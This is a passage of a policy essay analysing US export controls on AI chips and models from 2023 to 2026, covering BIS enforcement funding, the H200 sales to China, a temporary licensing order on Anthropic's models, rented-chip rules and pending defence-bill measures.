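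BIS was also slow to hire, especially at first. In fiscal 2023 it had money for 247 enforcement posts but used the equivalent of only 203 full-time staff. The bureau ended that year with $10.3 million uncommitted, so part of an emergency increase might have gone unspent. By the end of fiscal 2024 the uncommitted balance was down to $1.1 million, though 9 per cent of the bureau's posts were still vacant. GAO found that BIS had last done a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and couldn't show how it had calculated the number of posts it requested. BIS's slowness therefore explains some of the weakness in 2023 but much less of it afterwards.

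Relying on companies would have made sense, because a few of them handle nearly all the chips. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market and could refuse to supply server makers with poor controls. But the government would have had to make careless selling expensive, and BIS collected only $16 million in penalties in 2024. The settlements Kessler listed in 2026 were much larger, but none was with a seller of AI chips. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposed that Washington certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved logistics firms. Grunewald and Fist thought BIS could use its existing powers to make exporters report each sale of a controlled chip. They also thought chip designers could add software to confirm a chip's location, which the Chip Security Act would make compulsory. Measures like these would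 have cost the government little, so a tight budget is not a good reason for the delay in adopting them.

The Biden administration's small requests are evidence against the closing-window explanation, because officials who believed in it had every reason to ask for hundreds of agents, even if Congress was likely to refuse. The requests also don't fit well with a long-term effort to preserve a technology lead, which should have made them grow steadily. They are consistent with a government protecting chip sales, which would be expected to spend little on enforcement, but the same administration had overruled Commerce to ban the A800. Most likely, the few White House officials who cared about computing power focused on writing rules and gave little attention to the budget for enforcing them.

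The Trump administration looks far more determined in its budget requests. In June 2025 Kessler called the first one "the single largest investment in BIS history", according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The next would more than double enforcement spending again. Kessler told the House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The campaign group ARI (2026) praised the administration's "consistent advocacy" for the bureau's funding.

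Other decisions threatened to weaken enforcement. In early 2025 the White House budget office froze billions of dollars of emergency funding, which led the Senate Banking Committee to take up BIS's budget, according to Export Compliance Manager (2025). Congress had labelled $20 million of the bureau's money as emergency funding. BIS was also losing experienced staff. In May the administration dropped the diffusion framework, including its twice-yearly reports on chips in large data centres. Those reports would have been very useful to agents looking for missing chips.

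The administration also defended the money on commercial grounds. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). BIS says each agent has brought in an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, and the posts it requested for 2026 would have cost about $470,000 each. But the amount varies widely from year to year. In fiscal 2024, civil penalties and criminal fines came to about $11.5 million, or less than $80,000 for each of the roughly 150 agents. Someone who thought smuggled chips could decide the AI race would want the agents even if they brought in no fines.

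Stronger enforcement also suits a government that wants to trade chips for concessions or money. If Chinese companies can easily get smuggled B200s, Beijing has less reason to give anything up for legal access to weaker chips, and the Treasury gets no share of the revenue from smuggled chips. In the roughly three months after the United States banned the H20 in April 2025, more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips reached China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Buyers wanted the B200 most, and it was also the easiest chip to find.

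## The H200 decision and the controls of 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Trump administration closed an old gap in export enforcement, then reopened it six weeks later as part of a trade truce. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20. The government tightened controls again in 2026, first on two American AI models and then on rented chips. AI was advancing quickly throughout this period, so these decisions help show whether officials reacted to this progress.

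### A rule traded for rare earths

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Their stakes were added together, so two listed firms holding 30 and 20 per cent would be enough. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed by name. The new rule would not have covered Honor, because Huawei had sold that business outright.

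Ten days later China announced its rare earth controls, which also covered goods made abroad with Chinese material. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its newest restriction for a year. The American suspension began on 10 November.

This is one of the clearest exchanges since 2022 of an American export control for a specific Chinese concession. But BIS probably didn't write the rule to trade it. Critics had complained for years that the bureau was slow to close workarounds, and this one was well known. The rule also added little to the chip limits, which already covered every buyer based in China. An official who thought AGI was near could have given up the rule without much regret, so the trade is better evidence of the administration's willingness to bargain than of its view of AI.

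### The president's offer

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes an agreement that would give the government 25 per cent of the revenue, compared with the 15 per cent agreed for the H20. AMD could sell its comparable chip, the MI325X, on the same terms, according to JD Supra. Trump said that the deal did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the Rubin chips due to follow them.

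The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The table compares it with the H20, with a Blackwell chip and with the limits BIS set a month later:

| | H20 | H200 | Blackwell B200 | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | about 36,000 | under 21,000 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 | under 6,500 |

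By TPP, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20. It also reads model weights faster, which was the one job the H20 did well. An H200 takes about 14.6 milliseconds to read the weights of a 70-gigabyte model, compared with 17.5 for an H20. In July officials had defended H20 sales by calling the chip old and weak, but that defence was much harder to make for the H200.

The decision also doesn't fit Lutnick's idea of staying one step ahead of what China could build. If Huawei's 910C runs models at 60 per cent of the H100's speed, as one report suggested, the H200 is at least two-thirds faster than the 910C. And Huawei couldn't make nearly as many 910Cs as Chinese companies wanted.

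Trump named no Chinese concession in return. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, says the decision followed Trump's summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. It calls the result an agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which is odd if it had negotiated for them.

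The administration withheld Blackwell chips even though they would have earned Nvidia more, so officials evidently cared about more than sales and saw some danger in selling China the best hardware. But someone who thought the next few years could decide who led in AI would have been unlikely to sell the H200 either, because Chinese labs could immediately use it to train large models.

### The January rule

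The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below both limits in the table from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The new TPP limit of 21,000 was more than four times the 4,800 that BIS had kept since 2022. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have chosen the limit to let that chip through.

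The seller had to meet a long list of conditions. One was a cap on volume:

total TPP exported to China ≤ 50% of total TPP shipped to American users

The cap is based on total H200 deliveries to each country since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could send China up to 500,000. The cap would grow slowly once American buyers moved on to Blackwell. However, because it is based only on H200s, it doesn't reflect how much newer computing power each country has.

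The seller also had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers needed for similar or better chips. These conditions protect American AI developers and Nvidia's other customers, and they make sense whether the government is worried about AGI or about shortages.

BIS said it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That goal is much less ambitious than Sullivan's in 2022 of "as large of a lead as possible". Under the January standard, China could close most of the gap without the policy failing.

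The customer checks were meant to keep the chips away from China's armed forces and intelligence services. A seller had to describe the buyer's physical security, show how the buyer would screen its own customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. A cloud company needed BIS's permission to share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application. Read literally, this rule would stop the company from publishing the weights, since anyone could then download them. BIS said it would routinely check that the seller's statements were accurate, but checking who was logging in to a data centre in Hangzhou would be hard.

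Case-by-case review applied only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for direct shipments from there to China. It also required an independent American laboratory to test samples from every shipment in the United States. The chips therefore had to enter the United States first, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule.

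This roundabout route looks designed to avoid the legal problem with the H20 payments. The government may not tax exports or charge for export licences, but it may tax imports. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips passing through the country is in effect an export tax. BIS wrote licence conditions that also guaranteed the president's 25 per cent, which is relevant to the question of motive.

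Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is the market-share argument. BIS also exempted the rule from an executive order on deregulation because, it said, the rule's primary direct benefit was to national security. The administration had also cited national security when it banned the much weaker H20 nine months earlier, so that justification does not help in choosing between the explanations.

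### Approved and delivered

The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The total includes both AMD and Nvidia chips, and the committee did not say that every Nvidia chip was an H200. If all 879,000 were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 5.9 million H20s and would be almost eighteen times the three-year quota that Biden's diffusion framework would have given Poland.

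Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had been shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing began to approve imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most had to stay outside the mainland. The committee's figure for Tencent is 50% higher, perhaps because it includes AMD chips.

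By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Ya Libnan. Washington had approved ten companies as buyers. Even if all ten had received 10,000, deliveries would total 100,000, about 11 per cent of the chips approved.

Nvidia's accounts also point to a fairly small number. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, far fewer than the estimated 600,000 in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not have counted most of those as sales yet, or the estimate may be too high.

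On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It also left Chinese data centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Nvidia did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

In July, Kessler could fairly call the shipments trivial, but they were trivial because Beijing was keeping the chips out. The approvals better show what the administration was willing to let China have. If Beijing had let the chips in, these licences would have given Chinese developers more computing power than smugglers are thought to have supplied by the end of 2025.

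Events did not support the American argument about dependence either. Beijing limited imports even as Chinese companies' demand for computing grew, because it wanted them to rely less on American technology. Sullivan had said that China's leaders decided to reduce this reliance before the controls began, and their treatment of the H200 suggests he was right.

### Licences for Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. No American export control had covered such access before. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received the order at 5:21 that afternoon. It couldn't separate foreign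 users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter came after an American company warned that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Someone who got past them might use the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

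The fear had some basis. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But banning every foreigner was a very broad response to the danger of Chinese and Russian spies, and it cut off government users in allied countries without warning.

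Lutnick's letter was legally new because it treated a customer's use of a model over the internet as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The diffusion framework would have controlled a model's weights but not this use, and BIS had issued three opinions since 2009 saying that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

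The order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls.

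Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the order a remarkable contrast with the administration's hands-off approach to exports of American models. It also noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply-chain risk in February. That is hard to rule out because there has been no public explanation.

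Of the four explanations, a general wish to keep dangerous technology from rival militaries fits best. The order worked directly against the aim of having the world run on American AI. It also fits poorly with a race to AGI, because a government in such a race would be unlikely to lock foreign researchers at a leading American lab out of the lab's best models. It does show that senior officials now thought some AI models were dangerously powerful, but that belief was about hacking in 2026 and need not involve AGI. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, treated the reversal as part of a pattern of "flip-flopping".

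### Rented chips

On 19 November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power, their main substitute for buying chips, which it had left open since 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS applied the requirement to the chips, which it clearly has the power to control, rather than to renting them. In June Mayer Brown had pointed to a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, and took this as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau needed it.

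The rule came four years after CSIS first warned about rentals, and that delay is evidence against the closing-window explanation for most of the period. The rule is some evidence for that explanation in late 2026, because it followed a year of very fast progress by American labs.

However, officials had other reasons to act. Chinese companies could rent abroad the Blackwell chips they were not allowed to buy, so the rule also protects the limit Trump set in December 2025. BIS credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The council's involvement suggests a security motive. The Treasury's involvement is harder to interpret because Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led trade talks with China, where a new restriction could be useful.

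By the end of 2026, Washington had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s while making it harder to rent chips. This combination is strange if the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because rented chips are easier to cut off than delivered ones.

### Congress and the defence bill

Congress had not passed a law against any of the sales, but by early December it was close to restricting them. Three bills were on their way into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

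| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress more oversight of chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted |
| MATCH Act | Restricts China's access to sensitive chipmaking equipment |

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the first of these into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing objected to all three that month as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The full House had passed one version and the Senate's armed services committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke,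 2026), so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

In November, allegations about the personal conduct of Nvidia's chief executive gave the bills new momentum. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The head of an AI safety advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings argued that Trump would have to sign the defence bill because he wanted its military funding.

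The AI Overwatch Act, as Faisal describes it, would put into law the ban on Blackwell sales that the president already maintained. It would mainly stop him from dropping the ban or trading it away for at least 18 months. Lawmakers would have had less reason to do this if they had trusted Trump not to offer Blackwell chips to Xi.

The 18-month period could suit either someone who expected AI to become decisive very soon or someone who thought Blackwell would be safe to sell once a newer generation had replaced it. The MATCH Act's limits on factory equipment point to a longer contest.

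The Chip Security Act's deadlines look slow to anyone expecting AGI soon. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, complained in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that some of the bill's deadlines were "longer than my AI timelines". The 2025 version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman suspected that industry pressure had lengthened them. Congress would probably have kept the shorter deadlines if it were in a hurry. Rehman also pointed out that inspections were only one of several methods the department could choose, and that the bill called for "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for, instead of random ones.

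### Has Washington been racing?

In a paper written in October 2026 that warns against starting a race to superintelligence, Rendall and colleagues briefly cite the H200 decision as one sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They also note that neither country has imposed anything like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

The figure of 879,000 approvals, published a month later, strengthens their case considerably. The November rule on rented chips weakens it a little, although a position adopted only after four years does not show consistency. One could reply that the government should not be treated as a single actor, because Trump allowed H200 exports while the National Security Council and Congress pushed for tighter limits. That explains only some of the inconsistency, because Lutnick's department itself approved the chip sales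 and, within weeks, stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models.

The H200 decision is strong evidence against a race to build AGI first, but it is compatible with a race for customers. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Sacks and Krishnan define winning in a way that includes selling chips abroad.

### Are chips worth bargaining with?

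Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that both administrations overrated chips, whether restricting or trading them. It gives three reasons. Smuggling weakens the controls, better algorithms let labs do more with less hardware, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies rather than from building the best model. If chips matter less than Washington thinks, Beijing should not offer much in return for them.

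Beijing gave little in return and then refused most of the H200s. This only partly supports the argument, because Chinese internet companies still wanted the chips. Their government stood in the way because it wanted a domestic industry. Chips that companies value can therefore still be a poor offer in negotiations with their government.

The point about algorithms is also weaker than it looks. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies, and American labs can use efficient methods too. It also proposes thresholds on the computing power used to train models, which would achieve little if computing power no longer mattered. Two of its other proposals, limits on who may use a model and checks on who uses AI through the cloud, resemble what Washington tried in June and November.

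Washington got more from China for suspending the subsidiaries rule than for allowing sales of the H200, a far more valuable product. The rule had been in force for six weeks, and in return for its suspension China suspended rare earth controls that threatened factories around the world. For the H200, Washington got no announced concession from China and a 25 per cent tariff on chips that Beijing mostly turned away. The rule gave Washington more leverage because it hurt many Chinese companies at once and Beijing wanted it gone. A government that was mainly bargaining would have learned from the H20 that Beijing wanted Nvidia's chips less than it wanted the rule gone.
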